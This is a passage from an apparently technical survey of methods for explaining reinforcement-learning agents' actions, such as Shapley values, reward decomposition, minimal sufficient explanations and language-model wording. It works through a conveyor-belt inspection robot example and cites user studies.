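where n is the number of variables and the sum runs over every set C that doesn't contain i. In words, reveal the variables one by one, note how much each changes the probability of the action, and average the changes over all possible orders.

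Suppose that F, D and R are independent and equally likely to be true or false, and that the robot has inspected in state 111. With nothing known, the probability of inspecting is 1/8. It rises to 1/4 when one variable turns out to be true, to 1/2 with two and to 1 with all three. The first variable revealed therefore adds 1/8, the second 1/4 and the third 1/2. Each variable comes first, second and third equally often, so each gets

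(1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2) / 3 = 7/24, or about 0.29.

The three values add up to 7/8, the whole rise from 1/8 to 1. Shapley proved that his method is the only one that always distributes the whole amount, gives equal shares to players with equal effects, gives nothing to players with no effect and, when two games are added together, gives each player the sum of their shares in the two games.

Shapley values can also be negative. For the decision to wait in state 110, the same calculation gives 7/24 for R and −1/12 each for F and D. Having nothing within reach favoured waiting, while the running feed and the detected part favoured inspecting. A program that cites only positive values would correctly answer "nothing was within reach". Shapley values also work where changing one variable at a time fails. For the paused arm, if P and G are independent and equally likely to be true or false, each gets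 1/8.

### How to fill in the unknown variables

The calculation above assumed that all eight states are equally common. Suppose instead that the robot spent 40% of the logged time in 000, 30% in 100, 20% in 110 and 10% in 111. A program can use these frequencies to calculate v, considering only the logged states that match the known variables.

Before any variables are known, the probability of inspecting is 0.1. Learning that the feed is on rules out 000 and raises the probability to 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.17. Learning that a part has been detected leaves only 110 and 111, so the probability rises to 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33. Learning that something is within reach leaves only 111, so the probability rises to 1. This is the first order in the table, and the other five work the same way.

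| Order in which variables become known | Rise from F | Rise from D | Rise from R |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, D, R | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| F, R, D | 0.07 | 0 | 0.83 |
| D, F, R | 0 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| D, R, F | 0 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| R, F, D | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| R, D, F | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

R gets most of the credit because, in this log, something is within reach only when the other two conditions also hold, so knowing that R is true is enough to predict that the robot inspects. The feed gets almost no credit, although the robot would not have inspected without it.

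These numbers measure how much each variable reveals about the action, not how the policy uses that variable. A robot that ignored the feed and the camera and inspected whenever something was within reach would have produced the same log and the same three numbers. Beechey and colleagues give a similar example of a self-driving car that passes two junctions, following the arrows on road signs. The signs also show a distance, which the car doesn't use. The distance identifies the junction just as well as the arrow does, so each gets 0.25.

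The program can also keep the known variables at their actual values and copy the unknown ones from a randomly chosen log entry, whether or not the combination ever occurred. This is called the marginal approach, and matching on the known variables is called the conditional approach. The table compares them for the belt robot and for the robot that checks only R, with the values in the order F, D, R.

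| How the program fills in unknown variables | Robot that needs F, D and R | Robot that checks only R |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, all values equally likely | 0.29, 0.29, 0.29 | 0, 0, 0.50 |
| From the log, conditional | 0.02, 0.11, 0.77 | 0.02, 0.11, 0.77 |
| From the log, marginal | 0.13, 0.28, 0.48 | 0, 0, 0.90 |

Only the conditional approach fails to tell the two robots apart, but Beechey and colleagues still prefer it in most cases. The marginal approach can run the policy on combinations that correspond to no valid state, and they argue that the policy's response there can't be interpreted. They also point out that learned policies tend to use every input to some extent, so variables with no effect are rare.

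Their objection is good when a combination is impossible, but much weaker when it is only absent from the log. State 011 never occurs in this log, but it could occur tomorrow if the feed stopped while a part lay in front of the arm. The two robots differ in what the policy does in that state.

An answer to a "why" question should therefore start from single changes or the equal shares of 7/24, which correctly identify the conditions the policy depends on, rather than from the conditional values. The conditional values are more useful for choosing one reading to watch in order to predict the robot. They can also help shorten an answer. If F, D and R all made a difference and the worker wants one reason, R is a good choice, because something within reach is the rarest of the three conditions and people tend to want the unusual cause.

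### Explaining the choice or explaining the result

Early users of Shapley values in robotics and related fields often skipped such questions. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek report in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that researchers had applied SHAP, a popular software package, directly to learned policies or learned state values. The package treats the variables as independent. A bigger problem is that a policy and a value function need different explanations, since the policy determines what the robot does and the value function estimates how well things will go.

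The researchers show this with a small grid in which north is the best move from all four squares, so neither coordinate affects the choice of move. The two squares nearer the goal are worth 9 points and the other two are worth 8. When the researchers apply Shapley values to the estimated values, the north-south coordinate gets −0.5 in one of the farther squares, because knowing it lowers the expected score from 8.5 to 8. The coordinate therefore helps to predict the score but doesn't explain the decision to go north.

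A third proposed calculation measures how much a variable contributes to the result. It hides variables from the policy in one state, lets the robot act on what remains, and measures the change in expected reward. In the grid, both coordinates get zero. The calculation also distinguishes what affects the choice from what affects the result. If a car turns left because of a road sign at a junction where left and right lead to the goal equally fast, the sign explains the turn but doesn't affect the length of the journey. Someone who asks "why did you do that?" usually wants to know about the turn.

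Shapley values take a lot of computation whichever of these they explain, because the number of sets doubles with each added variable. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces the calculation with two neural networks. The first learns to predict the policy's action probabilities when some variables are hidden. States that differ only in the hidden variables give it the same input, so its best prediction is the average over those states, which is the v in the formula. The second network learns to turn these averages into Shapley values.

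The researchers tested the networks on versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind. In a version with 8 variables and 53 states, they could calculate exact values, and the mean squared error fell below 0.01. For action probabilities, a mean squared error of 0.01 means being off by about 0.1, nearly as much as D's entire share in the logged example. In the largest version, which had 36 variables and at least 280 billion states, training converged after a similar number of updates, but the researchers could not check the results against exact values. The method still has trouble with continuous states because recorded experience covers them too thinly. The researchers also haven't tested whether the explanations help people.

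### One relevant variable for power-plant operators

Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008), in *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, needed something simpler for a program that trains power-plant operators, who have to absorb a lot of information quickly during an emergency. The program solves a Markov decision process in advance, then uses the solution to recommend an action and explains the recommendation.

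At first an expert wrote the explanations. Trainees who received them needed significantly fewer attempts to complete a simulator task without errors than trainees who received only the recommendations. The researchers noticed that each of the expert's explanations started from the most important variable in the situation. They proposed two rules for finding that variable automatically, both of which change one variable at a time.

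- The utility rule picks the variable whose change makes the largest difference to the value of the state.
- The policy rule picks the variable whose changes most often alter the best action.

They compared the rules with the expert's choices in 30 representative states and reported generally strong agreement. They favoured the utility rule because it gave more specific results with very high accuracy. Ties probably explain part of this. In state 111 of the belt robot, for example, changing any of the three variables changes the action, so the policy rule can't single one out.

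But the utility rule can give a wrong answer to a "why" question, for example in state 110. If the belt is certain, as before, to carry the part into range at the next step, and the discount factor is 0.9, state 110 is worth 7.92 points, state 111 is worth 8.8 and the others are worth nothing.

| Change in state 110 | New state | Change in value | Does the best action change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 010 | 7.92 | No |
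| D | 100 | 7.92 | No |
| R | 111 | 0.88 | Yes |

The utility rule picks the feed or the detected part, because losing either would make the robot miss its next inspection, but neither is a reason for waiting. The policy rule correctly picks reach. The utility rule has the same fault as Shapley values applied to estimated scores, because it presents what matters for the result as the reason for the choice.

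The utility rule can have this fault even when it agrees with an expert. An expert who trains operators may well start with whatever is most dangerous, and the rule would do the same. Starting there may even be better for a trainee in an emergency, but a program that uses the rule shouldn't introduce the variable with "because".

The earlier state-variable method in the driving study was a later version of this approach. It came third of seven, behind two of the causal explanations. In the lane-change example, the single variable it gave was not enough. People often want only one or two reasons, but the robot has to choose the right one. "The car was in the left lane" is true of every move to the right from that lane, so it doesn't explain why the car made this particular move.

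### Impossible states and continuous readings

Every method that alters the state can create an impossible one. Suppose the belt robot's state contains both the distance to the part and the variable R, which is true at 80 centimetres or less. If the program sets R to true but leaves the distance at 95, the two values contradict each other. With an if-statement that reads only R, the robot would inspect. A neural network that reads both would also produce some action, but its training included no such contradictions, so that action isn't evidence of what the robot would really do.

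The solution is to change linked variables together, for example by setting the distance to 70 and R to true, and to treat them as one reason in the explanation. Beechey and colleagues suggest a similar method for robots with thousands of inputs, called groupShapley, which gives one value to a whole group of variables. Someone has to decide which variables belong together. For a robot arm, the grouping may come from its geometry, because the joint angles determine the position of the gripper and a program can't change one without the other.

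Continuous variables raise another difficulty. A yes-or-no variable has only one other value, but a part 60 centimetres away could have been 61 or 200 centimetres away. The robot inspects at 61 and waits at 200, so whether distance "made a difference" depends on the value the program tries.

Splitting the range into steps doesn't remove the problem. With steps of 10 centimetres from 0 to 200, distance has 19 other values, and 12 of them are out of reach. If the program counts changes of action, distance scores 12 and the feed scores 1. If it divides that count by the number of other values, distance scores 0.63 and the feed still scores 1, so the ranking reverses although the robot and the situation are the same.

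A better answer gives the point at which the action changes: "I inspected because the part was 60 centimetres away. Beyond 80 centimetres, I would have waited." A program can find that point by repeatedly halving the interval between a distance at which the robot inspects and one at which it waits. If it starts with 60 and 200 centimetres, it needs eight runs of the policy to locate the point to within a centimetre, provided the action changes only once between those distances. Marfil and colleagues also list work by Gjærum and colleagues, who obtain counterfactual explanations in real time from linear model trees, which are decision trees with a simple formula at each end point.

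To tell which of two continuous variables was closer to changing the action, an engineer needs to put them on a common scale. If the part is 60 centimetres away and the camera's confidence is 0.93, the readings are 20 centimetres and 0.13 from their limits. The engineer can divide each margin by how much the reading normally fluctuates. If the distance fluctuates by 1 centimetre and the confidence by 0.1, the margins are 20 and 1.3 times the normal fluctuation. A change in distance was therefore unlikely to prevent the inspection, but a slightly worse image could have.

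### Saliency maps and the need to test an attribution

Programs that play video games from the screen take thousands of pixels as input and have few named variables. Researchers often explained them with saliency maps, which give each pixel an attribution and show the high ones as bright patches. Someone who sees a bright patch over the ball might conclude that the program moved because of the ball.

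In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested explanations that people had based on saliency maps. They altered objects in the games and checked whether the results fitted the explanations. The results often didn't fit, and the researchers concluded that the maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses about a program's behaviour but don't establish them.

The later work on Shapley values gives attributions a more exact meaning, but they still need testing. Beechey and colleagues write that one can state how much a variable contributed, but any account of why is a hypothesis that someone must check. For a robot with named state variables, the check can take very little computation. The conditional calculation gives the feed a value of 0.02, and running the policy once with the feed off shows that the robot would not have inspected without it.

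## Justifying an action by its expected results

A robot can also explain an action by its expected results. If a worker asks why the arm is waiting in state 110, the robot can describe the present state ("the part is out of reach") or what it expects to happen ("the belt will bring the part within reach, and I can inspect it then"). *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reviews 16 methods that explain actions using expected states and 10 that use expected rewards.

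This kind of answer justifies the action by showing that it should turn out well. Whether the expected result is also the cause of the action depends on how the robot chose the action.

### The fewest results that justify an action

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, start from a policy that a program has computed from known transition probabilities and rewards. Their method first works out how often the policy will lead to each state. This number is the occupancy frequency, written λ. For a robot that starts in state s₀ and follows policy π, it is

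λ(s′) = [1 if s′ = s₀, otherwise 0] + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) λ(s)

where the sum runs over all states s. A visit now counts as 1, a visit one step later as γ, and so on. Suppose, as before, that the belt is certain to bring the part into range at the next step, that nothing after the inspection earns points, and that γ = 0.9. If the robot waits in 110, the occupancy frequency is 1 for state 110 and 0.9 for state 111.

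Multiplying each frequency by the reward in that state and adding up the results gives the value of the policy:

V(s₀) = Σ λ(s) r(s, π(s))

For the belt robot, this is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 8.8 = 7.92, the same value as before. Written this way, each term describes one result of the action, so a program can cite some terms and leave out others. States with the same reward share a term, which keeps the list of terms short even when there are millions of states.

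The program cites as few terms as it can while still proving that the action is best:

1. Sort the terms by how much each one exceeds its worst case, which is its frequency times the lowest possible reward.
2. Add terms from the top of the list, and count every omitted term at its worst case.
3. Stop when the total is higher than the value of every other action.

Suppose an action is worth 10 points, made up of terms of 6, 3 and 1, and the lowest possible reward is 0.

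| Terms cited | Value if the rest are worth nothing | Next-best action worth 7 | Next-best action worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | Not enough | Enough |
| 6 and 3 | 9 | Enough | Enough |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 10 | Enough | Enough |

The explanation needs two terms if the next-best action is worth 7 but only one if it is worth 5, so closer decisions need longer explanations.

In state 110, the belt robot's alternative is to attempt an inspection at once, which fails and loses 2 points. If the belt brings the part into range anyway, the attempt is worth −2 + 7.92 = 5.92. Citing only the coming inspection isn't enough to justify waiting, because the omitted immediate reward counts at its worst case of −2, so waiting is also worth only 7.92 − 2 = 5.92. The program has to add that waiting loses no points now.

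This is the right result, because the inspection will follow whichever action the robot takes. An expected result answers a contrastive question only if it differs between the two actions. "So that I can inspect the part when it arrives" therefore doesn't explain why the robot waits rather than tries now, even though it sounds like a good reason for waiting.

### Courses and handwashing

Khan and colleagues tried the method on a program that recommends university courses and on one that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands. The handwashing explanations were for carers, who would use them to check the prompts.

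| | Course advising | Handwashing |
|---|---|---|
| States explained | 182 | 382 |
| Terms available | 4 | 19 |
| Terms needed | 1 in 134 states, 2 in 48 | 2 in 142 states, 3 in 94, 4 in 119, 5 in 2, 6 in 25 |

In course advising, the second-best action was worth on average 46% as much as the best one when the explanation needed only one term, and 81% as much when it needed two.

The explanations are short but hard to understand. In one, the program recommends two courses because they are likely to take the student to six completed courses in the final term "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action". The program uses this wording whenever the recommended action's frequency is the highest but less than twice the next highest, so a student can't tell whether another choice would do equally well or much worse.

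According to one handwashing explanation, doing nothing will lead to a state without a prompt about 12.71 times. This count is low partly because the program discounts later steps by a factor of 0.95. Even if all 100 steps of the task passed without a prompt, the count would be only about 19.9.

In a study, 37 computer science students each rated three of the program's explanations and two written by human advisors. In the 111 ratings of the program's explanations, students said they could understand the explanation without further information 59% of the time and that it helped them decide 71% of the time. When asked which was most convincing, 57% chose both kinds of explanation together, 32% chose the advisors' alone and 11% chose the program's alone.

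Students initially disagreed with 26 of the recommendations, and the explanations changed their minds in 9 of those cases. The explanations can therefore be persuasive, but this doesn't show that the students were right to change their minds. In most of the other cases, they objected because the program did not account for something they cared about, such as their interests or career plans.

Many students also wanted to know why the program preferred its recommendation to their own choice, so Khan and colleagues extended the program to show the same terms for both. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, make such comparisons by predicting the outcome of each action at every future step. For the belt robot in state 110, waiting would give 0 points now and attempting an inspection would give −2, but both would give 8.8 at the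 next step, so the listener can see that only the first step differs.

### "Because it has a 70% chance of success"

*Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) explains a robot's action by the robot's chance of completing the task after taking it, because most people can understand a probability but have no use for a score in points. In the main example, a simulated robot learns to walk through a floor of six rooms to a table in the last one. Two routes lead there, and each of the four rooms in between has an exit that ends the attempt. After 50 rounds of training, the estimated chance of success from the first room was 70% for going right, 64% for staying put and 48% for going left. The robot could then say that it went right because that gave it the best chance of finishing the task.

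They propose three ways to get the percentage.

- **Counting.** Divide the number of times the robot took the action in that room and later reached the table by the number of times it took the action there.
- **Learning.** Keep a second table of values alongside the Q values, and update it after every step to estimate the chance of success.
- **Rescaling.** Calculate the percentage from the Q value as ½ log₁₀(Q / R) + 1, where R is the reward for completing the task, and limit the result to between 0 and 1.

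Counting includes all the failures from early training, so it can underestimate a robot that has since learned the task.

A more serious problem with rescaling is that it makes long routes look risky. A Q value of 0.621 and a reward of 1 give 89.7%, but the Q value is low partly because the table is several steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that is certain to reach the table in ten steps has a Q value of 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, which the formula converts to a 77% chance of success. Cruz and colleagues shaped the formula to fit the other two methods, and in the room task it agreed closely with counting. They then used it for an arm that sorts objects from camera images, where they had no counts to compare it with. The arm's stated chances of success, 59% for grabbing an object and 38% for moving left, may therefore be wrong.

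The learned percentage is a valid estimate of the chance of success, but the robot doesn't use it to choose. Suppose a short route takes two steps and succeeds 90% of the time, while a long route takes five steps and succeeds 95% of the time. If success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, the short route is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73 and the long one 0.95 × 0.59 = 0.56. The robot takes the short route, so it would be false to explain that it did so because this route has the best chance of success.

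Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, tested how people rate such answers. They recruited 228 people online and analysed 183 responses, excluding those from people who rushed through the survey. Participants saw two actions in each of four scenarios: a grid-shaped island, the rooms, the sorting arm and a physical robot. Each action came with a randomly assigned answer that cited either a Q value or a probability. For example, the robot explained moving east by citing either a Q value of −0.411 or a 65.6% chance of reaching the goal. Participants rated each answer's usefulness from 0 to 10.

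| Self-rated knowledge of machine learning | Q value | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Low (84 people) | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| High (22 people) | 7.33 | 8.36 |

The reported significance tests compare each type of answer with the midpoint of the scale, not with the other type. The gap between the two types among non-experts is large enough that it is probably real, but a bare Q value is a very weak baseline. Participants were not asked to rate an answer that cited the situation, such as "there is an exit on the right", or to predict the robot's next move.

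Non-experts also gave higher ratings to answers that compared two actions (7.88) than to answers that gave one probability (7.25). This fits the research on contrastive questions, but the two kinds of answer explained different actions, so the difference in ratings may be due to the actions.

### Splitting the reward into parts

A single Q value doesn't show which types of reward a program expects from an action. If a program playing a racing game swerves, the Q value of swerving doesn't show whether the program was avoiding an obstacle or heading for the finish. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues have the program learn a separate Q value for each type of reward, add them up, and take the action with the highest total.

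For the belt robot, the types could be completed inspections and failed attempts. In state 110, the separate values are:

| | Completed inspections | Failed attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8.10 | −0.18 | 7.92 |
| Inspect | 8.10 | −2.18 | 5.92 |
| Difference | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The bottom row directly gives the robot's reason for waiting, which is to avoid a failed attempt. It doesn't explain why the attempt would fail, so the worker still needs to hear that the part is out of reach.

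When there are many types of reward, the program cites only some of them. It adds up the chosen action's disadvantages, then cites the fewest advantages that together outweigh them. Suppose an action is ahead by 6 and 3 points on two types of reward and behind by 4 and 1 on two others. The 6-point advantage outweighs the combined disadvantage of 5, so the program cites only that one advantage. It also cites the 4-point disadvantage to show what the advantage had to outweigh. These explanations are usually shorter than Khan and colleagues' because they use the disadvantages the program predicted instead of assuming the worst case.

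The separate values have to describe what the robot will really do. In an earlier method called HRA, each type's value is calculated as if the robot will later act for that type alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested HRA in a small grid with gold and treasure. In the cell just below the treasure, the program kept walking into a wall because its values included the rewards for collecting the gold and then the treasure, although its policy would collect neither. The researchers' own method first finds the best action overall and then updates every type's value for that action. They prove that the values eventually become correct if the program stores them in a table and keeps trying every action.

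*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that HRA learned about as well as a program without separate rewards. This doesn't show that HRA's separate values describe its plans accurately, because a program can score well even when those values are misleading.

Reward decomposition is especially good at exposing faults in training. Juozapaitis and colleagues examined a program that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. Designers had added small rewards for flying slowly and staying near the landing pad, to guide the program while it learned. These rewards turned out to drive almost every decision, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should matter most.

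People without technical training can find such faults too. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, had 124 people with no background in AI watch a program play a simple strategy game. Each person saw bars for each type of expected reward, saliency maps, both, or neither. Those who saw the bars described the program's decision-making better. Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the program expected to lose points for damaging its own side even when it attacked an enemy. The program had occasionally attacked its own side at random during training, and its predictions still included those losses although it no longer made such attacks.

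The bars were less helpful for prediction. At three of the 14 decision points, people who saw both bars and maps predicted the program's next move worst, and people who saw neither predicted it best. Some participants who saw both complained that they had too much to take in.

More recent work uses language models with this method. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) gives a language model access to the separate values so it can explain them. *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model read the code of a reward function and split it into named parts. This saves an engineer some work, but the split could be wrong, so the engineer should at least check that the parts add up to the original reward in every logged state.

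### Chains from an action to a goal

Some actions help only through several later steps. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain such actions with a diagram of which variables affect which others. A person draws the diagram, and a program estimates the strength of each link from the data it records during training.

The main example is a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II with four actions and nine state variables. Building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which allows more units, which can destroy more enemy units and buildings. To explain an action, the program follows the chain of effects from the action to the final goals. If the chain is long, it keeps only the first and last links.

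To answer a "why not?" question, the agent compares the chains of the two actions. When asked why it built a supply depot and not barracks, it answers that the depot is "more desirable" because it gives more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. This answer comes from comparing the one depot the agent had with the three at which, according to the model, it would have built barracks. The listener would have learned more about when to expect another depot from the answer "I had only one depot."

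In a user study, 120 people watched clips of the game, read explanations and then predicted the program's next action eight times. They scored 2 points for a correct prediction and 1 for "I don't know".

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| One relevant variable that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
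| None | 8.53 |

The simpler chains led to significantly more correct predictions than one variable or no explanation, but the detailed chains did not. Compared with no explanation, the simpler chains added a little more than one correct prediction in eight. Chains had no significant effect on trust. The study doesn't show that citing results works better than citing the current state, because the single-variable explanations also cited an expected result.

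Someone has to know the causal diagram in advance, which is difficult when the robot is complicated. The same researchers' follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds decision trees but still needs the diagram, as Cruz and colleagues point out.

A bigger problem is that the policy barely affects the answer to "why?" The program looks up the action in the diagram and follows the arrows to the goals. Even if the policy had chosen at random to build the depot, the explanation would name the same variables.

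### When a good result is not the cause

The methods differ in how closely the results they cite are tied to the robot's choice.

| Method | What the answer cites | Does it determine the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | How often rewarded situations will occur | Yes, if the policy comes from the same model |
| Cruz and colleagues, counted or learned | Chance of success | No, the Q values do |
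| Cruz and colleagues, rescaled | Q value presented as a chance of success | Yes, but it isn't a true probability |
| Juozapaitis and colleagues | Expected reward of each type | Yes, through the total |
| Madumal and colleagues | Chain from the action to the goals | No |

Even a "yes" means only that the action is good according to a model. Khan, Poupart and Black acknowledge in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies* that their method cannot show that the transition probabilities or rewards are correct. Suppose the belt jams while the feed signal stays on. The robot's model still predicts that the part will arrive, so the robot keeps waiting and giving the same justification. The answer is faithful to the model, but a worker who relies on it could wait for hours.

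A learned policy can also do the right thing for the wrong reason. In the earlier example, parts out of reach always lie in shadow, and a neural network has learned to wait for the shadow to pass. If a separate program explained the wait by correctly calculating that it avoids a failed attempt, the worker would expect the arm to inspect a shaded part within reach, but the arm would wait.

If the policy chooses badly, a justification can make the mistake look sensible. Suppose glare on the belt makes the arm wait in state 111. The explanation "I waited to avoid a failed attempt" cites a real advantage, because one attempt in ten fails even in that state. But avoiding that risk gains only 0.2 points, while waiting loses 9 points from completed inspections. Khan and colleagues' method would find no sufficient explanation for waiting, because no set of terms can prove that an inferior action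 is best. A program that can't justify an action should report this to a technician instead of citing any advantage it can find.

An engineer can change a reward to check whether expected results determine the robot's choice. If a failed attempt earned 1 point instead of losing 2, a robot that plans each action from its model would attempt an inspection in state 110. A trained network would keep waiting until someone retrained it. The old reward shaped the network during training, so it is part of the causal history of the action, like the engineer who limited the arm's range.

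People need a justification when they have to decide whether an action is a good idea. A student choosing courses and an operator who has to approve a robot's plan both want to know what each choice leads to. A justification also suits questions about the rule itself, such as why the robot ignores parts whenever the feed is off.

When a robot does something unexpected, its explanation should start with the conditions that determined the action, because they help the worker predict what the robot will do and find the fault. The explanation can then give the expected result to show why those conditions matter: "I waited because the part was out of reach. If I had tried to inspect it, the attempt would have failed." An engineer can check the first sentence by running the policy with the part in reach, and the second by looking at the results of past attempts.

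## Putting the explanation into words

A finding consists of an action, the variables that made the difference, and the rule. For the inspection at 10:42, the action is "inspect", the variables are F = 1, D = 1 and R = 1, and the rule is that all three must be true. A sentence reporting a correct finding can still mislead, because someone has to choose how many variables to name, their order, the wording, and whether to include the rule.

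### How many variables, and in what order

An answer that names only one of the three variables, such as "I inspected because the part was within reach", suggests that this condition was enough on its own. If the log shows that it was the last of the three to be met, "I inspected once the part came within reach" is safer, because "once" presents reach as the final condition without implying that it was the only one.

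Listeners often assume that events happened in the order they are mentioned. "Something came within reach and I detected a part" suggests that the distance sensor reacted before the camera did. If the finding doesn't include the times, the program should describe conditions ("was within reach") rather than changes ("came within reach").

When the robot has to report two missing conditions, as in state 100, it makes sense to start with the one the listener can act on. But a fixed order works better for a technician who reads hundreds of answers in a log, because it makes the condition that differs easier to spot.

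### Numbers or words

Most people would call a part "near" at either 75 or 85 centimetres, but the robot inspects only the closer one. "Within reach" is a better phrase because its boundary is 80 centimetres, the distance at which the robot's action changes. An engineer can test any descriptive word by checking whether its boundary matches the point where the action changes.

An explanation that includes a measurement also needs the relevant limit. "The part was 82 centimetres away" doesn't explain the problem to someone who doesn't know the arm's range. If the robot adds "and I can reach 80", the worker learns both the reason and that a small push will help. For a part two metres away, "out of reach" is enough.

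Vague words cause trouble in questions too. In *TalkToAgent*, which answers questions about a learned controller for water pumps, a user can ask what would have happened under more "conservative" control. A language model turns the word into a number α, and the program recalculates the pump voltage at each step:

new voltage = last new voltage + α × (original voltage − last new voltage)

If a pump is at 4 volts and the controller would set it to 6, α = 0.5 gives 5 volts and α = 0.1 gives 4.2. Both settings are conservative, but they could lead to different water levels, so the answer should include the α that the program used.

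### Wording the rule

If a newcomer couldn't guess the robot's rule, the answer has to state it. To distinguish the rule from the facts, the answer can use the past tense for what happened ("the feed was on") and the present tense for the rule ("I inspect only when the feed is on").

The words that introduce the condition also matter. "I inspect only when the feed is on" correctly states a requirement. "I inspect whenever the feed is on" implies that the robot inspects in states 110, 101 and 100, when in fact it waits. "I inspect when the feed is on" could mean either.

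### Fixed templates

With a template such as "I [action] because [clauses]", the belt robot needs at most eight answers to "why did you do that?", one for each state. An engineer can read all eight before the robot goes into service. A robot with twenty predicates has about a million states, too many to read through, but the engineer can still check the forty phrases used to build the answers, two for each predicate.

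Mistakes can still arise when the program joins the phrases. In "I wait when nothing is within reach and the feed is on or I have not detected a part", a listener may group the first two conditions together, or the last two. In state 101, where something is within reach but the camera has recognised no part, the robot waits under the first grouping but not under the second. Adding "either" before "the feed is on" makes clear that the last two conditions belong together. Once someone notices such a fault, correcting the template fixes every sentence built from it.

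Templates are also bad at selecting which facts to include. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations of simulated rescue workers' behaviour from templates, a human expert and a language model. The templates often cited unhelpful facts, such as a room that someone was not in. The expert and the model mostly emphasised the same few useful facts.

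### A free rewording and how to check it

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations. It can shorten an answer, suit it to the listener and respond to follow-up questions, but it can also add things that sound right. Here are two wordings of the finding for state 111:

- **Template:** "I inspected because the feed was on, I had detected a part and something was within reach."
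- **Free rewording:** "I checked the new part as soon as it came within reach because I didn't want a faulty one to get past me."

The second is an invented example, but language models readily produce sentences like it. Checking it means splitting it into its separate claims and looking for each one in the finding.

| Words | Entry in the finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I checked" | Action: inspect | Supported |
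| "the part" | D = 1 | Supported |
| "new" | None | Added |
| "as soon as it came" | None | Added, though the log could confirm it |
| "within reach" | R = 1 | Supported |
| "because I didn't want a faulty one to get past me" | None | Added |

Then check in the other direction. F = 1 has no words in the sentence, so the rewording has also dropped the feed.

The additions would mislead the worker. "New" implies that the robot skips parts that someone has already checked, but the robot has no variable for whether a part has been checked. A robot that didn't want faulty parts to get past would presumably also inspect during a stoppage, but this one waits in state 011. If the engineer has entered the purpose of inspecting in the finding, the answer can include it as the designer's purpose.

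A program can do some of this checking. The engineer numbers the entries in the finding and instructs the language model to attach a number to every claim. The program rejects any sentence that contains a claim without a valid number, or that leaves out a cited variable, and uses the template instead. It can't check whether the words fit the entry. The model could attach R = 1 to "the part was right in front of me", which is wrong for a part 79 centimetres away. A person can compare the words with the entries in a sample of answers. A second language model can compare them in every answer, but it may also make mistakes.

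### Decision paths worded by a language model

Zhang Xi-Jia and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this approach in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025). Their main setting is a simulated disaster site with 20 rooms, where an engineer removes rubble and a medic rescues victims, some of whom lie under the rubble. Both are computer-controlled and follow one of three behaviours. Under "Search", they explore every room before they clear or rescue anything. Under "Rescue", they clear rubble and rescue victims as they find them. Under "Fixed", they walk a set route and ignore everything else.

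The researchers first train a decision tree to imitate the behaviour. For each action, a program turns every test on the tree's path into a short sentence and puts the result into a prompt with four parts:

1. A description of the game. It corrects things the language model would otherwise get wrong, such as which way is north and whether rubble blocks movement.
2. An explanation of what the path means, with a warning that the agent may not be acting sensibly.
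3. Three examples with explanations written by a human expert.
4. The path and the action to explain.

The program requests an explanation only if the tree's action matches the agent's. They matched in 83% to 100% of cases at the disaster site but in only 78% in a version of Pacman, so more than a fifth of the actions there would go unexplained.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the path with samples of the agent's earlier states and actions, or gave only the current state. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, and an expert judged them by hand. Each figure for Search and Rescue is based on 20 explanations. In "ambiguous" states, the current action fits both behaviours, and only the next action would distinguish them. In "short-term" states, the agent is about to reach its goal.

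| Situation | What had to be right | Path | Samples | Current state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, ambiguous | Strategy | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | Strategy | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Fixed | Strategy | 80% | 5% | 0% |
| Search, short-term | Exact goal | 70% | 95% | 90% |
| Rescue, short-term | Next action | 40% | 75% | 65% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to describe every agent as a rescuer, which was often right under Rescue but never right in the ambiguous Search states. The path helps because it contains information about the policy. If every test on it checks whether a room has been explored, rather than checking for rubble, the agent is searching. No language model could work that out from an ambiguous state alone.

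The bottom row shows that GPT-4 did worse with the path than without it when it had to predict the agent's next action from its own explanation. The path contains only the tests behind the current action, which give little information about what comes after the goal. The researchers suggest adding the current state to the prompt.

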